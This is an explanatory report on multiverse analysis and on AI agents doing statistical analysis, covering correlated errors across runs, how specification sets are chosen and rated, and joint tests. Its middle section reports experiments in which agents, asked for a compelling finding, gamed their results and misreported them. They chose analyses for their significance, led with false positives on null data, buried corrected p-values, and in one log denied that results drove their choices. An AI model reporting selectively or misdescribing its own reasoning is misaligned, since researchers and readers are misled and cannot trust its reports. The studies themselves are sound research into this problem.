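For this purpose, two analysts are independent if knowing one's error doesn't help you predict the other's. Running agents in separate containers doesn't guarantee this. If a model tends to leave outliers in the data, and they distort the estimate, its runs will tend to be wrong in the same direction even if none has access to another's work.

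A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra runs. Suppose each of *n* runs has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have an average correlation of *r*. The variance of their mean is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The mean of *m* fully independent analysts would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent analysts:

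*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective number of independent runs is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Together, the runs estimate the answer about as precisely as three or four independent analysts would.

| Number of runs | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
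| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.3, increasing the runs from 100 to 1,000 adds almost nothing. The correlations in the table are illustrative. The true correlation will vary with the model and the question, and a researcher can't work it out from how closely the runs agree.

Each run's error has a part shared by all runs of the model and a part specific to that run. The correlation between runs' errors is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Differences between runs reveal only the run-specific part. If the shared part is large, the runs can agree closely and all be wrong, and only an outside benchmark would show it.

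A higher effective number isn't always an improvement. Raising the temperature adds random variation to each run, which lowers the correlation between runs and raises the effective number. But it also makes each run less accurate and leaves the shared error as large as before, so the average is no closer to the truth.

Human teams aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and often the same original article. But they trained in different places, and in the finance study they disagreed on method choices that every GPT-5.2 run made the same way.

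Disagreement between agents is easier to interpret. If an audit finds no mistakes and two runs still reach opposite conclusions, the question allows both, however similar the models are. Gao and Xiao suggest that the spread among agents is a plausible lower bound on the spread among people. That may often be true, but GPT-5.2's estimates varied more than the human teams' on two of the six hypotheses, so the bound isn't reliable.

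### Several models, varied personas and human teams

Using several model families is the easiest improvement. Suppose errors correlate at 0.3 between runs of the same model and at 0.1 between runs of different models. Dividing 100 runs equally between two models raises the effective number of independent runs from 3.3 to 4.8, and dividing them among four raises it to 6.4. This gain is worth the small extra cost. Using several families also reveals forks that would stay hidden if every run came from one model that tends to choose the same way, such as the choice between dollars and shares.

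However, the models need to differ enough from one another. Huang and colleagues found similar choices when they tried three other OpenAI models. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same published research, and neither the Claude agents nor GPT-5.2 used the method that human teams used most often. If that is typical, the correlation between companies' models is well above zero, and adding more of them will soon stop helping.

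Personas look less promising. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, telling analysts what to believe changed little, while telling them to find support pushed the results in one direction and more than doubled the rejection rate. Neither instruction adds much independent judgement. None of the personas represented a different methodological training, such as an epidemiologist's or an economist's, so the experiment did not test that idea. An organiser could also assign missing methods to agents directly, but only after someone notices that they are missing.

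Donovan and Gao and Xiao also disagree about whether developers should want agents to vary at all. Donovan proposed choosing a correct answer for the finance questions and adjusting prompts, critics and feedback until agents reach it. Gao and Xiao argue for preserving the variation, because a model that always measured volume in dollars would look reliable while hiding a real ambiguity. Donovan's approach suits questions with a known answer. Open questions lack such a target, which he sees as the problem, and training agents to answer them consistently would mostly make their shared errors harder to detect.

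Human teams are the most informative check and by far the most expensive, but they needn't repeat every analysis. An organiser could draw a random sample of the questions that agents have answered and give each to several people, much as Aczel and colleagues did with published claims. Comparing the results would show how far the agents' typical answer is from the human one and which methods the agents leave out. The finance comparison covers only six questions about one data set and tested models from 2025, so it can't be used to correct results in other fields or from newer models.

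Such checks may become harder because coding agents are now common among economists. The 164 finance teams worked before research agents existed. If a human team now lets an agent choose its outlier rule, the human benchmark will include the agent's choice. Organisers would have to ask the teams to work without agents, or at least to record which choices an agent made.

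## Do AI agents report selectively when they choose the analysis?

AI agents often report selectively when someone asks them for a striking finding and lets them choose the analysis. How much they select depends on the model, the task and the wording of the request, and an agent that selects heavily in one study may not select at all in another. Stating a belief in the prompt, without asking for a particular result, shifted the findings of some models from early 2026 but not those of two newer ones.

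### Searching for findings where there are none

The clearest test uses null data, which researchers build or shuffle so that the effect being tested is absent. Any significant result is then a false positive, and without selective reporting, about 5% of results should be significant.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of the outcomes. In the prompt, they told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked it to discuss how exploratory its finding was. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up, the group of participants and the control variables.

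The last four columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.

| Agent | Led with a significant result | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Tests the agent counted (median) | Corrected for multiple tests | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 85% | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% | 312 | 100% | 25% |
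| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% | 378 | 96% | 10% |

Rates this high can arise even when every test is valid. Nine outcomes at two follow-ups make 18 tests, and if these were independent and the treatment had no effect, at least one would be significant in 60% of trials (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The outcomes are correlated, which lowers the figure, but an agent can also test subgroups such as women, parents or a single site, which raises it. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for this trial and ran them on fresh data with no effect. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, about what a valid test should give, so the false positives came from choosing among the tests.

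The amount of searching does not explain the differences between models. Opus counted the most tests and led with a significant result least often.

The first column also makes the Claude models look more misleading than they were, because most of their significant reports warned in the opening that the finding failed a correction or could easily be chance. Combining the first two columns shows that about 83% of Luna's reports, 62% of Sol's, 23% of Sonnet's and 19% of Opus's led with a false finding and gave no concrete reason in the opening to doubt it.

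Simulated data might encourage unusual behaviour, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with data from three published experiments. They shuffled the real treatment in two and added a made-up treatment to the third. GPT-6-Luna presented a significant result as its headline finding in 97% of 102 runs.

### Two published studies, analysed again

With real data, nobody knows whether a significant result is false. But an agent can be rerun from scratch on random parts of the data, which shows whether its choice depends on the results. If it does not, the agent should return to its original analysis equally often whether that analysis looks good or bad on the new sample. (Gunsilius and colleagues also use these reruns to correct the reported p-value.)

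They first used the survey data from the immigration study by Breznau and his co-authors. Writing as a team that works with groups that favour more open immigration, they asked GPT-6-Luna for its most compelling finding on whether immigration erodes support for welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions, and all six estimates were negative. It led with the question about support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = .012).

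The agent chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 samples where the analysis gave a p-value at least that low, compared with 32 of 500 where it did not. In its log, the agent had described the other regressions as a "breadth check" and denied that the results were driving its decisions. An agent's account of its own motives is therefore poor evidence that it didn't choose an analysis for its result.

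The client's politics made little difference to which analysis the agent led with. On the full data, 13 of 20 runs led with the same analysis when the client favoured more immigration, and 11 of 20 led with it when the client favoured less. The agent preferred significant results regardless of which side they supported.

The other reanalysis used a 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants, in which David Card and Alan Krueger examined whether a minimum wage increase in New Jersey had affected employment. This time the agents were prompted for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify. The table shows how often each agent returned to its original analysis.

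| Agent | When the analysis looked at least as significant as before | When it looked less significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, disguised data | 77.7% | 77.2% |

The three GPT agents were about twice as likely to choose their original analysis when it looked good. One of them, Luna, had choices such as whether to count full-time employees or convert part-time jobs to full-time equivalents, and whether to adjust for restaurant chain. It picked each of the main options at least twice as often when that option gave the most significant result. But it still used its default measure of employment 39% of the time when another measure would have given a lower p-value. A reviewer built on GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses sound, so checking the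 quality of the final analysis would not have revealed the selection.

Sonnet kept to one specification almost regardless of the data. In 97% of reruns it declined to lead with the most compelling result, and in one report it wrote that picking the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of sessions, so it may have been following a study it had memorized. Gunsilius and colleagues tested for this by disguising the names, years and scales in the data. Sonnet still showed no selection, although it named the original study in 11% of those sessions.

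None of this makes Sonnet immune. The same model led with a significant result in 74 of the 100 simulated trials.

### Why the agents' own corrections failed

Many agents noticed that they had run a lot of tests and adjusted their p-values. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, capped at 1. The Holm correction does the same to the smallest p-value but adjusts the rest less. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, which raised its p-value from .027 to .70.

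Such a correction is valid only if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis they might have reported with different data. Sol listed only the tests it had run. In 25% to 36% of reruns, it chose an analysis that wasn't on the list, and the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194 across different samples of restaurants. The correction itself therefore depends on the data, which is the forking-paths problem that Gelman and Loken described.

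Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem. Sol's reruns produced 129 distinct analyses, but a Bonferroni correction for only 38 tests would raise a p-value of .027 to 1. The agent's list was too short for a valid correction, yet correcting for it would still make the finding non-significant. Even correcting for a complete list would only limit the error rate across everything the agent might report. The correction would be too strict for an analysis the agent nearly always chooses, and could be too lenient for one it chooses only when the result is significant.

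The agents also applied corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings. The other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs, but they usually left the corrected p-value out of the opening and never returned it as the finding's p-value.

Sol also missed some real effects. It reported the same analysis in all 49 simulated trials with a true effect, but corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 trials. It would have remained significant in 39 with a correction based on how Sol's choice to report the analysis depended on the analysis's result.

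### Agents with opposing beliefs

An agent can also favour results that fit a belief. To test for this, Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing personas on four questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. Each persona consisted of a short description of a scientist's views and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, with no request for a particular result.

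For each question, 20 agents per persona worked through ten rounds. In every round an agent fitted ten specifications, looked at all its results so far and planned the next ten. At the end it picked one of the 100 as its main finding. The agents used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and a run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

In the first round, opposing personas gave nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. The gap widened over later rounds, and again when the agents picked their main findings.

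The final gap on immigration was 0.020, meaning the two personas' average estimates of how much a one-point rise in the immigrant share changes support for welfare differed by 2 percentage points. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it.

That percentage is less reliable than it looks because its human benchmark compares teams that had different expectations but not necessarily different politics. Miao and colleagues labelled human teams "anti-immigration" if they had strongly expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, and "pro-immigration" if they had doubted it. Borjas and Breznau had instead grouped teams by their views on immigration law.

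The finding that agents with opposing beliefs reached different results doesn't depend on the comparison with humans. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents' choices could produce opposing results from noise.

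Neither side simply did worse work than the other. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The results above include only analyses that passed. Human experts rated a sample of 40 analyses, of which 31 were accepted by most of their raters. The experts often disagreed with one another, so a pass means only that an analysis had no obvious serious error.

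### Exploring, interpreting and picking

An agent can bias a report when it explores specifications, when it interprets the estimates, and when it chooses which estimate to report. In the invented tutoring study, an agent that expects tutoring to work might mostly try specifications that keep extreme scores, where the estimates run from 2.35 to 4.20 points. If it then gets a much lower estimate with those scores dropped, it might dismiss that result as a flaw in the method. Finally, it might pick the 4.20 for its report.

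Miao and colleagues found biased exploration in the agents' choice of immigration measure. Estimates tended to be positive when specifications used yearly migration flows and negative when they used the share of residents born abroad. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The logs also contain examples of biased interpretation. Two agents with opposing personas ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those differences. The adjustment was reasonable, and it made negative estimates more common across the whole set of specifications. The agents were biased because they looked for a problem only when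 the result was unwelcome.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested interpretation alone by giving a language model finished results, so it had no analyses to explore or choose between. They combined four sets of results with four instructions and collected 480 responses, which another language model scored. When the results showed a real effect and the prompt called for brutal criticism, 97% of responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none under a neutral prompt. The brutal-criticism prompt also told the model to ignore anything positive, so much of the error may have come from following instructions.

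The model's answers did not always shift in the direction the prompt requested. When the model was given a study too small to settle the question and told to look for encouraging signs, it usually declined to claim an effect, but in every response it overstated the evidence for no effect. It made no such errors when the results contained an obvious confounder (another variable that explained the apparent effect), whatever the prompt asked for.

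Miao and colleagues measured picking by comparing the average estimate in the last round with the estimates the agents finally reported. They attributed the earlier growth of the gap, from round 1 to round 10, to exploration. Picking and exploration both contributed substantially on all four questions. The calculation does not separate out the effect of interpretation, because an agent's reading of one round shapes what it tries in the next.

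If an agent tries a balanced set of specifications and reports only the best, disclosing its run log will reveal the results it left out. But if it explores only one side, the whole log will lean that way, and readers could wrongly assume the log is balanced because it is complete.

### Why some studies found little effect

Other experiments suggest that agents resist pressure to report selectively, though this depends on how the request is worded. In a February 2026 working paper, Samuel Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda, the agents' estimates stayed stable even when the prompt explicitly asked for significant results, a request the agents refused as scientific misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents searched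 systematically through specifications, and the estimates rose most where the research design left the most choices open.

Bertran and his co-authors likewise found a large effect from telling agents to find support, but little effect from telling them what to believe. The table lists these results with the others.

| Experiment | What the prompt contained | Room to search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
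| Asher and colleagues | Direct request for significance | Four studies with little or no effect | Estimates stable |
| Asher and colleagues | Search presented as reporting uncertainty | The same four studies | Inflated estimates |
| Bertran and colleagues | A belief | Fixed estimand | Little change |
| Bertran and colleagues | Instruction to find support | Fixed estimand | Large change |
| Miao and colleagues | A belief, with a reminder every round | 100 required specifications | Opposing results |
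| Gunsilius and colleagues | The same, with two newer models | 100 required specifications | No results in line with the persona |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Request for a compelling finding | Open choice of outcome and participants | 54% to 98% false positives |

One likely reason for the conflict is how much the agents searched. Miao and colleagues required 100 specifications and told agents to vary the outcome, sample, model and much else. If they had stopped after round 1 and compared the averages, they would have found almost no effect of belief either. They also told the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round, and these repeated reminders may have caused some of the later growth.

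The freedom to choose the estimand seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand in advance, the gap between personas was similar, presumably because agents could still produce it through their remaining choices.

A blunt request for significant results can also be less effective than a polite one. Asher's agents refused to look for significance until the prompt gave them a respectable reason. Similarly, in Gunsilius and colleagues' work, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the "most statistically compelling" result in the minimum wage study, but usually led with a significant one when a team needed a "compelling, defensible" finding. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

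The model made the largest difference in the persona experiment. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration question with the original prompts, after correcting a released data file that had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant results that matched their persona, much as in the original experiment. No agents reported such results with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

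Nobody has varied the wording, the amount of searching and the model separately in one experiment, so how much each contributes is unknown. But the newer models' resistance to personas doesn't extend to other kinds of pressure. GPT-6-Luna ignored its assigned politics, yet it favoured significant results in the same immigration data and reported false positives in nearly every simulated trial.

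## Who decides which specifications are reasonable?

In most multiverse analyses, the author decides which specifications are reasonable, and an author can choose a set of specifications to get a preferred result as easily as they can choose a single analysis. Other experts, earlier papers or AI agents can supply the set instead. That makes abuse harder, but no set is neutral, because qualified people and capable models often differ on which analyses are sound.

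### The criteria for inclusion

According to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, a specification belongs in the set if it is a sensible test of the research question, is likely to be statistically valid and is not redundant. In the invented tutoring study, an analysis of attendance would not test the question, which is about scores. Counting one pupil's two sittings as two pupils would be statistically invalid. Converting every score from points to percentages would be redundant, since it would give the same answer in other units.

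Most real choices are less clear-cut, and someone has to apply the criteria to them. Any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards someone has chosen, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge about their own AI auditor. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, complained that researchers rarely explained why they treated options as interchangeable. They proposed asking at each decision, before seeing the results, whether there is any reason to expect the options to give different answers.

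### When options are not equivalent

One measure may capture a concept better than another, which Del Giudice and Gangestad call measurement nonequivalence. They take an example from a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. The study's grid included more than 15,000 shortened scales, made from any combination of items in longer questionnaires. One full questionnaire has 25 items and a reliability of about .80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores is signal and the rest is noise. Versions with one to four items have expected reliabilities of only .14 to .39.

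Noise makes correlations look weaker. If the other variable is free of error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.18 with the full questionnaire, 0.12 with four items and 0.07 with one. Thousands of short scales therefore pull the median estimate towards zero, however strong the real relationship is.

Options can also estimate different things, which is called effect nonequivalence. Adding a covariate often causes this. Suppose tutoring raises scores by 3 points, 2 of them because tutored pupils do more homework. A regression that ignores homework estimates the total effect of 3 points. One that adjusts for homework compares pupils who did equal amounts, so it estimates only the remaining 1 point (assuming nothing else affects both homework and scores). Both regressions are correct, but they have different estimands,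 so a specification curve that mixed them would make a stable effect look fragile.

Adjusting for the wrong covariate can bias an estimate. In an example by Del Giudice and Gangestad, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, because something else must account for their tiredness. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a negative association between inflammation and depression even if neither affects the other. But if age influences both inflammation and depression, leaving it out biases the estimate. An analyst needs a theory of what causes what before deciding whether a covariate belongs in the model.

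Researchers have not agreed on whether analyses with different covariates belong in the same robustness test. In a 2018 version of their paper, Simonsohn and his colleagues described analyses with and without certain covariates as "different answers to different questions" that should not usually be part of a robustness test. Yet the 2015 paper that introduced vibration of effects varied only the covariates. It used every combination of 13 covariates to predict deaths, for 8,192 models per predictor. Some of the covariates, such as diabetes and physical activity, could be either confounders or steps on the path from the predictor to death, so large changes in the estimates were to be expected.

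Finally, options can differ in precision. In one study of social class and generosity, the possible exclusion rules left between 114 and 300 participants. The standard error with 114 participants is about 1.6 times as large as with 300, so a result could lose significance even if the estimate stayed the same.

Del Giudice and Gangestad use these comparisons to sort decisions into three types.

| Type of decision | Situation | What the analyst should do | Example |
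|---|---|---|---|
| E (equivalence) | No reason to expect different answers | Combine the options in one multiverse | Three common outlier cutoffs that remove almost the same people |
| N (nonequivalence) | One option is better for this question | Use the better option, or study the other separately | A composite of several biomarkers or a single biomarker |
| U (uncertainty) | The options may differ, and nobody knows which is better | Run separate multiverses and compare them | Whether fatigue causes depression or results from it |

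The harm from treating Type N decisions as Type E compounds across forks. If there are five forks with two options each, and one option is better at each fork, only 1 of the 2⁵ = 32 specifications (3%) is fully justified. With three options at each fork, the share falls to 1 in 3⁵ = 243 (0.4%). Even if two of the three options at each fork are good and only one is poor, just 13% of the specifications avoid every poor option.

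### Padding the set and leaving options out

An author can hide an effect by adding weak specifications to the grid. Del Giudice and Gangestad illustrated this by simulating 300 people in whom inflammation had a direct standardised effect of 0.20 on depression. They first built a grid by mechanically combining 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four outlier rules. The resulting 1,216 estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, and only 27% were significant. A reader who saw only these figures would probably conclude that inflammation had no effect.

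They then justified each choice in turn and kept six specifications, with two composite measures of inflammation and three outlier cutoffs. All six estimates were significant, with a median of 0.15. (The biomarkers are imperfect, so an estimate somewhat below 0.20 is what one would expect.)

Those six specifications assumed that fatigue results from depression. Six more assumed that fatigue is a cause of depression, and their estimates ran from −0.04 to 0.01, none of them significant. The small grids showed that the answer depended on the causal role of fatigue. The two theories fitted the data equally well, so only outside evidence could decide between them. Del Giudice and Gangestad concede that most investigators would also have spotted the role of fatigue in a specification curve of all 1,216 estimates. The median and the share of significant results would not have shown it.

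An author who wants to protect an effect can leave out the options that threaten it. In the tutoring study, removing the option to drop extreme scores leaves 16 specifications, with estimates from 2.35 to 4.20 points. The curve would look complete, and every estimate on it would favour tutoring.

The same thing can happen by accident. Gao and Xiao had AI agents build multiverses for ten published papers, then had another company's model repeat the process. In one paper, the treated and comparison groups had drifted apart before the treatment began by nearly as much as the published effect. The agents in the main audit adjusted for this trend in every specification, and the published conclusion survived in 10% of them, with an estimate that was significant and had the same sign. The other model never proposed the adjustment, and the conclusion survived in 46% of its specifications. Every missing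 fork that Gao and Xiao saw made the paper look more robust, though omitting an option that favoured the paper would have made it look weaker.

Padding is easier to catch than omission because a critic can see the weak options in the grid but has to think of the missing ones. Preregistering the grid stops an author from choosing options after seeing the results, but it does little against padding, because an author can predict beforehand that a noisy measure will shrink an effect. It also offers little protection when the data already exist and the author may have explored them.

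### Who could draw up the list

There are at least six ways to fix the set.

| Source of the options | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Knows the data and the theory | Can pad or omit after seeing the results |
| A preregistered list by the author | Does not depend on the results | Has the author's blind spots and can still contain padding |
| Earlier papers | The author cannot invent convenient options | Repeats the field's bad habits, and papers often omit steps |
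| Crowdsourced raters | Draws on wider expertise | Slow, and depends on who takes part |
| An agent that lists options and another that rates them | Quick and cheap | The agents may share blind spots |
| Code from many finished analyses | Turns up choices nobody thought to list | Popular choices may still be bad ones |

Authors can combine drawing specifications from earlier papers with preregistering them. Steegen et al. took many of their options from earlier papers by the researchers whose work they were checking, and the guide by Short and colleagues includes advice on preregistering a multiverse.

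*Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions* (Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough human procedure. People recognise the word "dog" faster just after seeing "cat", and the team wanted to know whether the word pairs that show the largest effects in English also do so in German. They collected data-processing steps from 34 earlier papers and asked researchers what steps they would take themselves. They received 67 replies and discarded three that relied on generative AI. The papers and the remaining replies yielded 18 decisions with two to 25 options each, or about 1.7 billion combinations.

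In a second survey, 56 of the researchers marked each option as appropriate or inappropriate and ranked the ones they accepted. This took a median of 56 minutes. Heyman and colleagues suggest keeping the options that more than half of the raters consider appropriate, and raising the threshold, for example to 60%, if the grid is still too large to run.

A majority vote on each option can still produce specifications that hardly anyone would defend. If 60% of raters accept each option and their opinions are independent, only about 0.01% would accept all 18 choices in a specification (0.6¹⁸). Real opinions are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but the problem remains. Heyman and colleagues also describe a way to avoid it, by running only each rater's preferred analysis from start to finish. That gives at most 56 specifications, each of which at least one expert endorses as a whole.

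Gao and Xiao's system replaces the experts with agents. One agent reads a paper's data and code and lists 138 to 266 options, each tied to a named variable or file. A separate agent rates every option against the criteria of Simonsohn and his colleagues before anyone runs the alternatives. Across the ten papers, it rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, and in some cases it rejected a paper's main choice.

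The rating agent also chooses which decisions to vary. The first agent identified between 10 and 28 decisions in each paper, but the rating agent selects the four to eight it considers most consequential and fixes the rest at a default. The results can therefore leave out the alternatives for a decision even when all of them were valid. An agent may have less reason than an author to favour a conclusion, but its operator could give it a reason in the prompt.

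### Recovering forks from finished code

All these lists depend on somebody thinking of a fork or writing it down. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, took a different approach and worked backwards from code that analysts had already written. Their system has five stages:

1. **Segment.** A language model separates the lines of each script that contain an analytic decision from those that don't, such as lines that load a file. It then links each decision to any sentence in the analyst's report that describes it.
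2. **Canonicalize.** The model merges decisions that differ only in wording. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did, and doubtful cases stay separate.
3. **Organize.** The model groups competing options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. If so, the options belong to different forks.
4. **Plot.** A viewer displays the forks and links them to the code. It shows which forks are associated with different results but not which option leads to which result, so users can't simply pick the options that give the answer they want.
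5. **Evaluate.** Audits run throughout the process, and a person rules on cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

Balaji and colleagues tried this on 204 of the AI analyses that Bertran and his co-authors produced from the red-card data, and on scripts from 19 of the original human teams. They recovered 777 options at 317 forks, for $804 in model fees. Only 17 of the forks came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and clearly divided them.

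The total of 317 is probably too high, because the system keeps cases separate when it is unsure whether to group them. Repeating the grouping step on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were much more stable. Every fork that more than ten analyses had reached in one build of the map reappeared in a second build.

Between 7% and 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning they were in the code but not in the report. This figure roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus to read the reports, and they have not established which model was more accurate. In a separate check, they recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the reports alone. Presumably many reports mention a step without giving enough detail to identify the choice. A grid based on published methods sections would miss such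 choices too.

Fixed lists of categories also miss many choices. Bertran and his co-authors used 21 categories for the agents' choices, but 33% of 1,120 recorded items fit none of them. ForkSCOPE found at least 91% of the decision points on their shorter list of 11, but 60% of the most frequent decision points in its own map had no counterpart on that list.

Some of the additional items on the longer map don't belong in a multiverse. One is searching through specifications outside the submitted code, which matters for disclosure but shouldn't be added to a grid as an option. Another is turning off software warnings, which may not affect an estimate at all. The 60% therefore overstates how many useful forks the fixed list missed. The method also needs a large collection of finished analyses, and the collection used here came mostly from a single model working on a single data set.

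### How reliable are validity ratings?

Somebody has to judge whether the options are reasonable, whatever their source. In the persona experiment by Miao and colleagues, the AI reviewer passed 86% of the agents' analyses, and majorities of three human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. These similar rates don't show whether the AI reviewer and the human experts passed the same analyses.

The human reviewers often disagreed about which analyses to pass. Their agreement was 0.30 on AC1, a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. Individual reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average, and at that rate an AC1 of 0.30 means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Two people who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²).

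The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything. Its pass rate was stable when Miao and colleagues repeated the review, but that doesn't show that its judgments were correct.

Part of the difficulty may be that the reviewers saw only a structured summary of each analysis, covering matters such as the outcome, sample, controls and model. Without the code, they could not have caught a coding mistake or a decision the summary left out.

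Raters disagree about individual options as well as whole analyses. When Gao and Xiao compared their ratings with those of the other company's model, the two sets of ratings agreed on 221 of the 334 options that appeared on both lists, or 66%. They agreed on 74% of options about how to estimate an effect but only 60% of those about what to measure and in whom. The overall verdicts matched for six papers out of ten.

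Three of the four mismatched verdicts came from the choice of significance test. In a paper with randomly assigned treatment, Gao and Xiao's rating agent chose a test that repeatedly redraws the assignment, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. The other model chose a bootstrap test designed for data with few groups, and 38% survived. The auditor applies one test to the whole grid, so this single judgement can outweigh hundreds of ratings of individual options.

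When two raters disagree, including every option that either accepts makes it harder to leave out reasonable options but easier to pad the set with weak ones. Including only the options both accept has the opposite effect. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the forks that several models propose. An author can then publish the ratings with the results so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

A stricter standard for reasonable specifications would have changed little in at least one large audit. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* reports that, on average, 24% of specifications supported a paper's finding, compared with 23% when the grids contained only options rated valid. The two percentages correlated at 0.97 across papers. But this comparison can't show the effect of options that nobody proposed, because it only removes options from an existing list.

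## How can thousands of specifications be summarised and tested together?

Researchers can reduce a multiverse to one number, such as the median estimate, and check how often data with no effect would give a number at least as extreme. If this rarely happens, they can conclude there is an effect in at least one specification. To claim an effect in most specifications, or in a particular one, they need a stricter method.

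### Why 600 significant results are not 600 pieces of evidence

Suppose 600 of 1,000 specifications give a significant result. If each had its own sample, this would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, since chance would produce about 50. But the specifications in a multiverse share the same data and often differ in one small choice, so a sample that shows an effect by chance will show it in most of them. If the test statistics are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, about 3% of samples with no true effect will give at least 600 significant results.

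Some researchers still count specifications as if they were independent. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* ran 576 specifications and used binomial tests to check whether more than the 5% expected by chance were significant. For a subset of 288, about 7.6% had to be significant to pass the test. That threshold is right for independent results, but if the results have a correlation of 0.9, about 11% of samples with no effect would exceed it. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2023) accounts for the correlation by using resampling to estimate how many significant results to expect when no effect exists.

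Pooling the estimates can go wrong in the same way. An ordinary meta-analysis of *K* separate, equally precise studies of the same effect divides the standard error by √*K*. If someone applies it to *K* analyses of one data set, the uncertainty shrinks towards zero as *K* grows, although nobody has collected new data.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, used 1,667 specifications from Orben and Przybylski's study of teenagers and digital technology to show how large the error can be. Ordinary pooling estimated the association between technology use and well-being at −0.010 (95% interval −0.011 to −0.009). The Bayes factor in favour of an association was 2.3 × 10⁷⁸, meaning the data were that many times more probable if there was an association than if there was none.

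Bartoš and his co-authors then gave each specification a weight of 1/*K*, so that the data counted only once. The interval widened to between −0.03 and 0.01, and the Bayes factor became 49.7 in favour of no association. This Bayes factor partly reflects an assumption that any real association could be large, so the interval is a safer guide.

### The joint test of a specification curve

No simple formula describes how 1,728 overlapping regressions vary together. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore rerun them on data from which they have removed any effect. For an experiment, the test has five steps:

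1. Run every specification on the real data and calculate a statistic that summarises the whole curve.
2. Shuffle the randomly assigned variable, such as the names of the hurricanes. This breaks any link between the names and the deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and calculate the same statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
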